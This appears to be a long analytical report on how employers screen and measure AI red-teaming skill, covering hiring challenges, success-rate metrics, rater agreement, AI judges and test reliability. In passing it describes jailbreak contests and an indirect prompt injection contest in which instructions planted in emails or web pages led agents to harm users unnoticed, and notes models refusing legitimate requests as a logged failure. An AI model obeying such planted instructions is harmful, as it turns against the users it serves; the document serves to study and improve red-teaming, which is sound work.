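# Can Adversarial Evaluation Skill Be Reliably Measured Before Someone Is Hired?

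## What AI red teamers do and how they are screened today

AI red teaming, also called adversarial evaluation, is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find and report its weaknesses. Most of it targets large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly the agents that companies build on them, which browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf. AI companies, government institutes and specialist firms need people who can do this well. Many use a challenge-based screen, a hiring step in which candidates attack a model or system and are scored on the result. This assumes that the score predicts how well a candidate will do the job, which hiring researchers know how to test.

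*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours through the Cold War. The US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to probe its own classified systems, and the wider security industry followed. Language models became targets in late 2022, when ChatGPT let anyone with a browser try to attack one in plain English.

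A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and, in some products, separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Most outsiders picture jailbreaks when they hear "red teaming". Jailbreaking is also the easiest part of red teaming to test, because a computer can often mark an attempt as a success or a failure.

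### The parts of the job

In the winter after ChatGPT's release, when formal red teams for language models barely existed, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked these models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). The interviewees included professors, a game designer, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into clients' computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Inie and colleagues described the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual, though "manual" is now out of date. Employers now advertise red teaming as a profession. Judging by the adverts and accounts from people who do the work, the job has five parts.

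**Choosing what to test.** At a 2024 contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, the organisers gave entrants a model and its model card, a public sheet of claims about what the model does well and how often it fails. They paid for flaws that the card had missed. In an account for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission describes starting with an ordinary jailbreak, which worked and earned a bounty. The prize was for evidence that the model would give legal advice, get the law wrong and make up legal documents. The winner credits the result above all to understanding the difference between a single vulnerability and a flaw that makes a model unsuitable for a whole class of uses, so choosing what to test was a good part of the achievement.

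**Eliciting failures.** This is the part that contests reward, and it has become more technical. Matt Fredrikson runs Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers and hosts public red-teaming contests. As Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports, Fredrikson finds that attacks on agents take far more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that the pool of people both able and willing to do it has shrunk. Some of the work has also moved from typing to programming. In its 2026 advert, UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* lists the building of automated attack methods among its typical projects. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.)

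**Harm recognition** means judging correctly whether an output would cause harm in a given field or to a given group, and how severe the harm would be. A tester can fail at this even when elicitation seems to have succeeded. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a set of filters, many of the high-scoring outputs contained the key words on the marking rubric but lacked the detail anyone would need to act on them. These outputs counted as successes under the rubric, but a tester who knew the relevant science would have recognised that the detail was missing.

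**Judging severity.** Judging severity is part of recognizing harm, but employers often list it separately because it determines what gets fixed first. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, then using both scores to judge how serious a finding is. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which a tester looking only for jailbreaks would never log. OpenAI's job advert for a cyber *Red Team Specialist* similarly requires the hire to distinguish a mere policy failure from real-world risk by weighing how feasible and reliable the attack is, how much it helps an attacker, and what that attacker could already get elsewhere. Most of this requires knowledge of hacking rather than of language models.

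**Red teamers need to write reports that others can reproduce.** The judges returned the DEF CON winner's first jailbreak report with advice on how to improve it, and the winner added statistics. They later returned the legal-advice submission too, asking for 20 different prompts instead of eight. For the top tier of prizes, the organisers wanted hundreds of samples to show statistically that the misbehaviour was real. Commercial clients expect much the same. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers reproducible transcripts, severity judgments and the raw data on every attempt.

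Individual testers do not necessarily have to do all five. Majumdar and colleagues insist that red teaming is a team exercise in which technical people look for model vulnerabilities, domain specialists evaluate real-world effects, and nobody treats the number of clever "gotcha" flags as the goal. An employer who takes that view can hire for different strengths, but then needs to know which strength a given test measures.

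### Who does the work

Crowdworkers write attacks as short tasks on an online platform and are paid by the piece. Competition entrants attack models for prize money, and almost anyone can sign up. The community around Gray Swan's contest site, the Arena, grew to about 15,000 people on the chat service Discord. The top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contractors work for a firm for weeks or months at a time.

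Domain experts contribute knowledge of chemistry, law, medicine or a particular region, and may never have attacked a model before. Microsoft recruits some of its outside help for such knowledge, and *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes its alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. Permanent staff do the widest range of work. UK AISI's team designs experiments, builds tools, publishes research and briefs developers and governments. Most of its salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

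People move between these groups, mostly from contests into paid work. In June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) reported that more than ten contractors and several full-time employees had been hired directly from Arena participants. In a separate announcement, Gray Swan said it had connected dozens of entrants to contracts and jobs, counting all employers. Vetting tends to increase with the commitment, because a poor permanent hire can set a team back a year, while a poor crowdworker wastes only a few of the client's tasks.

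### The screens in use

The shortest documented hiring process is that of Trajectory Labs, which is recruiting a contract red teamer for an AI security startup. It consists of a quick form, a practical challenge and a 30-minute interview. According to the listing, *AI Red Teamer*, the ideal candidate has a track record of successful jailbreaks, can write Python scripts and works independently. The job board flags the text as an AI-generated summary, so the details could be slightly off. A 30-minute interview leaves little time to find out how a candidate judges severity, unless the challenge has already covered it.

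Anthropic screened applicants differently for its Constitutional Classifiers programme, the test of filters mentioned above. It received about 800 applications and invited 405 people. Applicants placed themselves in one of three groups: newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, and full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn their living from rewards for reporting security flaws. They also answered open-ended questions. Anthropic used its own model Claude 3 Opus to grade the answers from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. This screen went somewhat beyond self-report, but it still relied on what applicants wrote about themselves and did not require them to break a system.

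The group's later activity gives a rough idea of how informative such a form is. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of the 405 became active, a low bar that required at least 15 queries to the system and at least three blocks by the filters. More than half of a group that Anthropic had chosen partly for effort therefore did very little. This is a harsh test of the form because participants, unlike salaried employees, earned money mainly by succeeding, and many may have considered the odds and left.

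A competition record can also serve as the screen. In spring 2025 Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a month-long contest in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 forbidden behaviours. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top ten entrants won fast-tracked job interviews at the two organisations. The contest ranked entrants by their number of unique breaks, and a break with serious practical consequences counted the same as a trivial one. The top five all finished on 924, which looks very much like the maximum possible score, and speed decided their order.

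NIST, the US standards agency, values these contests because they show how well a model's defences hold up against human attackers who adapt. A simple count of breaks suits that purpose, and the leaderboard of humans is a by-product. Employers still use the leaderboard. Gray Swan staffs its private testing for AI developers with the Arena's top performers. As part of that testing it sells severity judgments, which the 2025 ranking did not measure. The company describes these testers as hand-selected, so it may well check for that skill in some other way.

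The fullest public account of a longer test comes from penetration testing, an older and closely related trade. *Story of a Pentester Recruitment 2025* (Silent Signal, 2025) describes the challenge that Silent Signal, a Hungarian firm of about 20 people, used to hire 14 testers over nine years. Candidates picked a 72-hour window, attacked a small purpose-built website, and wrote up their findings as if for a client. If the founders liked the report, they invited the candidate to an interview and went through the report line by line.

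Silent Signal deliberately ignored the severity ratings in candidates' written reports and discussed severity in live interviews instead. One of the founders would play the chief executive of the company that owned the fictional website, and the candidate had to explain why a given finding mattered. The vast majority rated severity on gut feeling, and even some senior people struggled. The firm did not reject anyone for this alone because it thought the skill was easy to teach. It was stricter about basic understanding of how web technology works. The founders concluded that the challenge, a three-day test with a written report, had failed to filter out candidates with weak fundamentals, whom they identified only in the live interviews. This is one firm's impression from several dozen interviews, with no control group, but the test that missed these candidates was much closer to real work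 than a jailbreak puzzle is.

Employers filling permanent posts in 2026 tend to stack several steps. UK AISI tells applicants for its Misuse Red Team to expect some or all of the following:

- an initial assessment
- a screening call
- a research interview
- a technical assessment
- a behavioural interview
- a final conversation with senior leadership

For technical posts in general, UK AISI's *Careers* page lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. The AI security firm Irregular starts with a form and a chat of 15 to 30 minutes. Its *Work with us* page then lists either a take-home assignment of about five hours or an hour-long online interview, followed by two or three technical interviews, a conversation about organisational fit, and references. SpecterOps (2025), a security consultancy, gives candidates about a week for a technical challenge, followed by an hour-long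 interview with three senior consultants. OpenAI's advert describes the duties in detail but doesn't mention the hiring steps.

### Predictors, criteria and correlation

Each of these screens yields a score, even if it is only a pass or a fail. Hiring researchers call a pre-hire score a predictor. The criterion is the measure of later job performance that the predictor should forecast. For a contest, the predictor might be the number of breaks, and the criterion a manager's rating of the person's findings after a year. Anthropic's programme produced a similar pair of numbers, a grade on the application and a count of target questions answered afterwards, though the count is closer to a contest result than to a job rating.

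The usual summary of how well a predictor works is the correlation coefficient, *r*. To compute it, take each person's two scores and express each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). Multiply the two numbers for each person, then average the products over all *n* people:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*ₓ*z*ᵧ

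where *z*ₓ is the standardised predictor and *z*ᵧ the standardised criterion. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the predictor forecasts the criterion perfectly, and at 0 it is no help (or at least no help that a straight line can capture).

An *r* of 0.3 is ordinary in hiring research but easy to misjudge. Suppose a firm hires 100 red teamers, sets their test scores aside, and rates everyone's work a year later, and that both the scores and the ratings follow a bell curve. If the test were worthless, about 25 of the 50 highest scorers would be in the better-performing half. At *r* = 0.3, about 30 would be, and at 0.5, only about 33. Of the ten highest scorers on a test with *r* = 0.3, about three would be below-average performers. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in performance associated with the test score, here 9%.

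A 30-to-20 split makes a cheap test useful to a firm filling dozens of contract places, but it is weak evidence for ruling out a particular candidate who failed one puzzle.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether an employer can reliably measure this skill before hiring breaks down into four.

1. **Is the score consistent?** Five people tied on 924 breaks in spring 2025. If the same five would finish near the top again, against other models and other targets, then the ranking reflects something lasting about them. Researchers call this reliability, and it comes first because a score that is mostly luck cannot forecast anything.
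2. **Does the score predict later work?** Someone who clears a practical challenge should go on to find more flaws, or more important ones, than someone who narrowly failed it. The correlation between predictor and criterion, the validity of the screen, puts a number on this.
3. **Does it measure the right thing?** A test can predict how many jailbreaks a person will produce and miss whether that person can tell a dangerous output from a harmless one. Silent Signal had to hold interviews to see how candidates judged severity.
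4. **Is it fair?** A long unpaid test favours people with free evenings. Silent Signal says it made its 72-hour window deliberately too large, to leave room for jobs, studies and families. There is a legal side as well, since a screen may have adverse impact, meaning that it selects members of one legally protected group at a substantially lower rate than another.

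## What counts as good red-teaming work

To check whether a hiring screen works, an employer needs a good criterion, meaning a measure of how well the people it hired do the job. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991), a study of measuring performance in American military jobs, calls finding a good criterion the most fundamental problem in this kind of research. It uses the psychologist Robert Thorndike's term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of selecting someone. For a red teamer, that goal might be the harm prevented by finding flaws. Nobody can count harm that never happened, so every employer uses a substitute measure.

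A stand-in for job performance suffers from criterion deficiency if it leaves out an important part of the job, and from criterion contamination if something other than job performance affects it. The US military long judged its entrance tests by how well they predicted recruits' grades in training. Those grades came largely from written tests, so they depended more on verbal ability than the job does (contamination). They also left out the handling of equipment (deficiency).

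These faults do the most damage when the hiring test shares them. If an employer judges its red teamers by how many jailbreaks they produce, a jailbreak puzzle will probably look like an excellent test and a test of harm recognition will look nearly useless, even if the employer badly needs people who recognise harm.

To compare the candidate measures, suppose that Ana and Ben each spend a month on the same model and make 400 attempts. Ana finds 200 variants of a flaw that the developer already knew about, each rated 2 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Ben finds three separate flaws that nobody knew about, each rated 5. Most people would say that Ben had the better month.

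### Success rates and counts

Attack success rate is the most common measure in red-teaming research. If it is defined as the share of attempts that succeed, Ana's rate is 50% and Ben's is under 1%. Ben's rate is low partly because looking for something new leads to more failed attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare success rates that mean different things. A published rate is usually the share of *goals* met, which rises with the number of tries per goal. In one comparison, researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but they had picked the best of 392 responses per goal for their own method and taken a single response for the rival. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98% (1 − 0.99^392). The paper is about models and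 attack methods, but its points apply to people too. A tester with more patience, or a script, can outscore a better colleague by making more tries.

The goals themselves can be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another research team's test set. Complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine, so a tester who gets a model to comply with those two hasn't found a flaw.

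An employer can drop the rate and count findings instead, but this gives people a reason to find the same thing many times. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened at Anthropic, which recruited 324 American crowdworkers. They made 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and with different safeguards. Each attack was a conversation on a topic of the worker's choice, and the worker rated its success from 0 to 4 at the end. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so working faster paid better. Some wrote one template and changed a word or two each time, which produced many attacks but little information. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so a few people's habits could shape much of the data.

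Gray Swan's 2025 contest counted only unique breaks, so simple repetition didn't count. This still requires a rule for deciding when two breaks are the same, and under a loose rule Ana has 200 findings.

### Agreeing on whether an attack succeeded

Both rates and counts assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. To test this, Ganguli and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 attacks and had three reviewers rate each one on the scale that the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

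κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's ratings. Attackers called about 35% of their attempts successful. If every rater said yes that often, any two would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed about 77% of the time.

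The improvement from leaving out the attacker suggests that people see their own attacks differently from how others see them. Such differences are common at work. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering 37,752 people, found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them. Self-reported success is therefore a poor criterion of good red-teaming work.

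Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some of the disagreement may reflect a vague question. With a precise definition of success, three annotators in *JailMeter* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 responses. They rated different material, so the definition may not explain all of the improvement. Some harms are also hard to judge. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people who tried to elicit harmful outputs in sessions of about 45 minutes. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

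Human review is slow, so many organisations have a language model do the judging. Several recent studies compared such judges with human raters and found mostly good agreement:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between an AI judge and human raters, and 0.76 between the humans. Each person rated only 30 responses.
- The researchers behind *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) picked responses that they expected to be hard to rate. They agreed with their AI judge on 91% of verdicts about whether a response was unsafe, and on 79% of verdicts about whether a model had refused a harmless request.
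- *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested AI judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Three judges reached kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus. The majority vote of the three did well overall (0.74), but its agreement on individual criteria ran from 0.34 to 0.97.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models, then tested four AI judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. That left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, which probably explains much of the gap between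 this result and the better ones. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total, when they are 22%, so the exact rate of false alarms is uncertain.

In a contest with an AI judge, only the outputs it flags earn points on the leaderboard. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack method with the highest success rate fell to last place once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The same correction could change a ranking of people just as much.

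A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, the measured rate is then

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60% if, for instance, *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 on one system, while *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30 on the other. Two equally good testers could end up 14 points apart because their attacks produce different kinds of text. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the text raised the share of harmful outputs that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points.

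Human labels can leave things out too. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had complied and ignored whether its instructions would work. That is a reasonable way to study refusals, but it scores a useless answer as highly as one that works.

### Severity, novelty and coverage

Rating each finding for severity favours Ben if the employer averages the ratings (5 to Ana's 2), but favours Ana if the employer adds them up (400 to Ben's 15). Adding them up can introduce two biases that SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the main American society for workplace psychologists, lists besides deficiency and contamination. The units of the scale may be unequal, so that the step from 4 to 5 is worth far more than the step from 1 to 2. The employer may also give the wrong weights to the parts of a combined score.

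Severity ratings are also noisy, even in ordinary computer security, where a scoring system called CVSS was designed to standardise them. In an expert discussion for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), one participant described scoring the same vulnerability twice, without new information, and getting two different results. The others generally expected to be inconsistent too. This evidence is anecdotal but telling. The severity of a tester's findings also depends on the target. Someone who tests a shopping assistant will have fewer chances to find a catastrophic flaw than someone who tests a model with advanced knowledge of biology.

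A novelty score separates Ana from Ben most sharply, provided it compares flaws and not wording. One of the diversity scores in *PersonaTeaming* (2025), a study of automated red teaming, rises as prompts share fewer words, so Ana could do well on it by rephrasing. Amazon (2025) took a more useful approach with its Nova models. Its internal team, which developed over 300 attack techniques, considered how new a technique was to a particular revision of the model, how effective it was and how likely it was to succeed. Such comparisons depend on what the developer already knows, and outsiders often can't see its private list of known flaws. An outside tester may therefore spend a week rediscovering a listed flaw and score lower than an equally skilled employee who could look it up. A novelty score can also be raised by finding new but harmless flaws.

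Coverage is the range of risks that a tester examines. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that crowdsourced teams with little time tended to stick to risks where success came easily, so more complex risks could go untested. A coverage score would reveal gaps that a count of successes would hide, but the usual way of scoring coverage is crude. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an automated system triggers, so one shallow hit in a category counts as much as a thorough examination. The paper partly makes up for this by also reporting the rate of discovery, severity, false positives, reproducibility and novelty.

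All of these measures work badly for a tester who carefully examines a sound system and finds nothing, because this useful work scores zero on nearly all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of findings does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers had little access or few resources. To tell a careful search from a lazy one, an employer has to look at what the tester tried.

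### Reports and managers' ratings

A count of successful attacks measures only one step of red teaming, and much of the job happens after a flaw is found. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One described a day of reading about new threats, designing tests with colleagues, simulating attacks, analysing the results and writing a report with suggested improvements for other departments.

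An employer could instead measure how many of a tester's reported flaws the developers reproduced, or how many they fixed. Either measure rewards clear writing and good evidence, but undercounts flaws that appear only once in a thousand tries, which can still affect many people if the product has millions of users. A fix rate also depends on the client. One outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that furious leaders had ordered the team to stop its attacks: "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win." Even an excellent report may achieve little with such a client. The employer also decides how much a tester can cover. Another interviewee, at a social media company, worked from an assigned list of keywords, and the team's discussions never went beyond the lists.

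A manager's rating can take all of this into account, including the client's obstruction and the careful search that found nothing, and most employers already have such ratings. But ratings can also reflect things other than the quality of the work. According to SIOP, supervisors' ratings vary with how much they like the employee, what they expect from the person's qualifications, and whether the two share an ethnicity. Knowing how someone did on a hiring test can also bias the rating. A manager who knows that a new hire won a jailbreak contest may rate that person higher, which would make the contest look more predictive than it is.

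Two supervisors also often disagree about the same person. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* gives the usual estimate of reliability between supervisors as only about 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) raised it to 0.65, with 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones. We can only guess how well managers of red teamers agree, but the work is technical and hard to observe, so there is no strong reason to expect better than average agreement.

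Ana's and Ben's results come out as follows:

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 50% | 0.75% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 3 |
| Distinct flaws | 1 | 3 |
| Total severity | 400 | 15 |
| Average severity | 2 | 5 |
| Flaws new to the developer | 0 | 3 |
| Risk categories with a finding | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Use of the report | Helps to close one known flaw | Reveals three unknown flaws |
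| Manager's rating | Depends on the assignment and the manager | Depends on the assignment and the manager |

Ana wins easily on the three measures that are simplest to automate: success rate, number of successes and total severity. Yet for some assignments, Ana's month would in fact be the better one. If the developer had just patched the known flaw, 200 variants that still worked would show that the patch had failed. Developers also use attacks as training data. In 2022 Anthropic collected 17,739 attempts on a single model, largely to train another model that scores how harmless a reply is. That training required many attempts, though copies of one template would add little.

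An employer therefore has to decide what it wants from a tester before choosing a criterion. For a general role, counting distinct flaws, weighted by severity, seems better than counting every success, as long as at least two people rate the severity without knowing who found the flaw. The quality of reports needs a separate rating. SIOP likewise recommends using several criteria, because a single one rarely captures everything that matters.

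### The same attacker with different instructions

Even a good measure can give unfair comparisons if testers receive different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, how narrowly they named the risk, and whether they defined harm. They ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words.

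The researchers then ran a simulation using instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's 2022 study. They rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and used them on five models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacking model, its method and its settings stayed the same throughout.

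Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often with definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%). Short and long instructions did better (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%). Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model as the attacker, and again with it as the target.

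The evidence is weaker for examples and definitions than for the level of detail. The researchers assigned the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between the five exercises may explain part of those gaps. Another limitation is that a single AI judge scored every attack.

Using an AI attacker let the researchers hold the attacker's ability constant, which is impossible with people, who learn and get tired. The success rate was still 50% higher with some instructions than with others. A gap of that size between two human testers with different briefs would therefore be poor evidence that one is more skilled.

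The simulation cannot show how much instructions affect people, because a person can ask the organisers what they meant, or guess what the organisers want and ignore the wording. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may lower success by triggering refusals. If the attacking model is the one refusing, human testers may show no such effect. The simulation also did not compare attackers of different ability. If new instructions raised everyone's score equally, the ranking would stay the same, and a ranking is often all an employer needs. The researchers describe the work as a reason to run studies with people, not a replacement for them. Until someone runs such studies, the safest course is to compare only testers who had the same instructions, targets and time.

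### How a noisy criterion hides a good test

Random error in the criterion makes a hiring test look worse than it is. The size of the effect follows from the attenuation formula:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(criterion reliability)

The true *r* is the correlation the employer would see if it could measure job performance without random error. Suppose it is 0.50 and the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.36. The employer would then observe 0.50 × √0.36 = 0.30, and might drop the test as mediocre even though unreliable ratings lowered the correlation. With a reliability of 0.52 it would observe 0.36, and with 0.65 it would observe 0.40.

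Researchers often use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. The result depends heavily on the reliability they assume. An observed 0.30 becomes 0.50 if the reliability is 0.36, but only 0.42 if it is 0.52, and 0.37 if it is 0.65. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* therefore recommends using a figure for the specific job, or from the organisation itself, instead of a general average. The 0.32 from Anthropic's study is unsuitable because it is a kappa, not the kind of reliability the formula requires, and it describes verdicts on single attacks. A score that averages a year of such verdicts would be more reliable, because some of the random errors cancel out.

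Scores on practical exercises need the same averaging. The National Research Council reports that when Marine riflemen performed the same hands-on tasks on two occasions, the reliability of individual tasks ranged from 0.17, for an advanced exercise with a squad machine gun, to 0.73, for land navigation. The Marines' overall score combined 15 tasks, but an employer that rates a red teamer on one big project is relying on something closer to a single task.

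The formula corrects only for random error. If managers know who did well on the hiring test and rate those people more generously, the observed correlation will already be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

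## Whether red-teaming skill is stable enough to measure

Random error affects hiring tests as well as performance ratings. If the person who wins a jailbreak challenge on Monday would come tenth on Thursday, an employer who hires Monday's winner is choosing largely at random. Reliability puts a number on this problem. Imagine that each candidate could take endless versions of the same test, with no memory of the earlier ones. Each person would have a long-run average, and any single score would be that average plus an error. Then

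reliability = *V*ₚ / (*V*ₚ + *V*ₑ)

where *V*ₚ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the long-run averages across people, and *V*ₑ is the variance of the errors.

The figure depends on the group being tested as well as the test. Among candidates of nearly equal skill, *V*ₚ is small, so a test that easily separates novices from professionals can be nearly useless for ranking ten finalists.

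Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, treats the error as a sum of several errors. To estimate each one, researchers have the same people perform several tasks, on several days, in front of several observers. In a red-teaming challenge, four sources of error matter most:

- The task may happen to suit one candidate and not another.
- The candidate may be tired or distracted on the day.
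- Scorers disagree, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022 about which attacks had succeeded.
- The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and fail five minutes later.

A published reliability figure may cover only some of these. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports a reliability of 0.81 for a surgical skills exam using a common formula that measures how well the exam's parts agree with one another, and 0.70 using Shavelson's approach. Only 13 surgeons took the exam, so both numbers are rough.

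### How much luck a short test contains

Suppose one candidate succeeds on 10% of attempts in the long run and another on 5%, a large difference. An employer gives each of them 20 attempts and hires whoever has more successes. If the attempts are independent, the better candidate leads about 61% of the time, they tie 21% of the time, and the weaker candidate leads 17% of the time. With 200 attempts each, the better candidate would lead about 96% of the time.

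In the same example, if half of all applicants succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 5%, a score based on 20 attempts has a reliability of only 0.15. Reliability rises to 0.65 with 200 attempts and 0.80 with 440.

Picking the top scorer from a large group makes luck matter more. If 50 candidates all have a true success rate of 5% and each makes 20 attempts, there is a 55% chance that at least one succeeds four or more times. That person would appear to have a success rate of at least 20%, despite being no better than the other 49.

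Real success rates can be lower still. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest on Gray Swan's platform. Entrants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent harm its user without the user noticing. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. At that rate, a typical entrant has a 52% chance of no successes in 20 attempts.

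Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models they had already beaten. Many failed the second time, though at least half of the reruns succeeded on the Claude and GPT models and on several weaker ones. The contest had so many entries that it tried each attack only once per model. If an attack works half the time, a single trial is equally likely to give the candidate full credit or none. An employer with a few dozen applicants can remove most of this error by running each final attack ten times and scoring the proportion of runs that succeed, which takes computer time but none of the candidate's time.

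The calculations above probably understate the role of luck in a real contest, because attempts aren't independent. Someone who finds an idea that works will use it again, so one discovery can produce dozens of successes. In the Arena, one person produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks. These show that the person had one very good idea, but they are much weaker evidence that the person would have another.

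### Evidence that people differ

Testing can help only if red teamers differ in skill. The best published evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's 2022 study, in which crowdworkers attacked randomly assigned models. Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model called a linear mixed model to estimate how much more or less successful each worker was than the average attacker. They measured success by how harmful the worst reply in each conversation was, as scored by another AI model. They adjusted for the target's size and safeguards, the harmfulness of the attacker's stated plan, and the platform that had supplied the worker.

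The researchers plotted these estimates with 95% confidence intervals, ranges that would contain the true value about 95% of the time. They concluded that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. This is good evidence that the differences aren't all luck, since each estimate is an average over many conversations with randomly assigned models.

This does not yet show that a test could find these people. Among 324 workers, a few intervals would miss the average by chance. The paper doesn't report what share of the variation in scores lies between people, which would be more useful. The intervals also describe performance on topics the workers chose themselves. A worker who used one template 500 times would get a very precise estimate of how well that template works. The researchers mainly wanted to compare models, and they used the estimates to check that differences between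 attackers hadn't distorted the comparison. They had no reason to ask whether the same attackers would do best again.

Dziemian and colleagues searched the Arena's attacks for groups of nearly identical ones that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The group with the widest reach worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The four groups that covered the most scenarios came from four people, each of whom supplied one entire group. Nine people contributed to the fifth, which covered only three scenarios.

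The result shows that a few entrants made discoveries of unusual breadth. Four people in 464 may have had a rare talent, but the result doesn't establish that. The researchers grouped attacks by the similarity of their text, and attacks by the same person tend to have similar text. If ten people had used the same idea in ten different wordings, this method could have missed the connection. The researchers also caution that entrants may have drawn on the same known techniques.

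The third piece of evidence comes from a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve secret strings. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran the ten-day contest, which had 11 AI targets. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 people who registered solved at least one task. These 217 solved a median of 10 of the 11 tasks, and 72 solved all 11.

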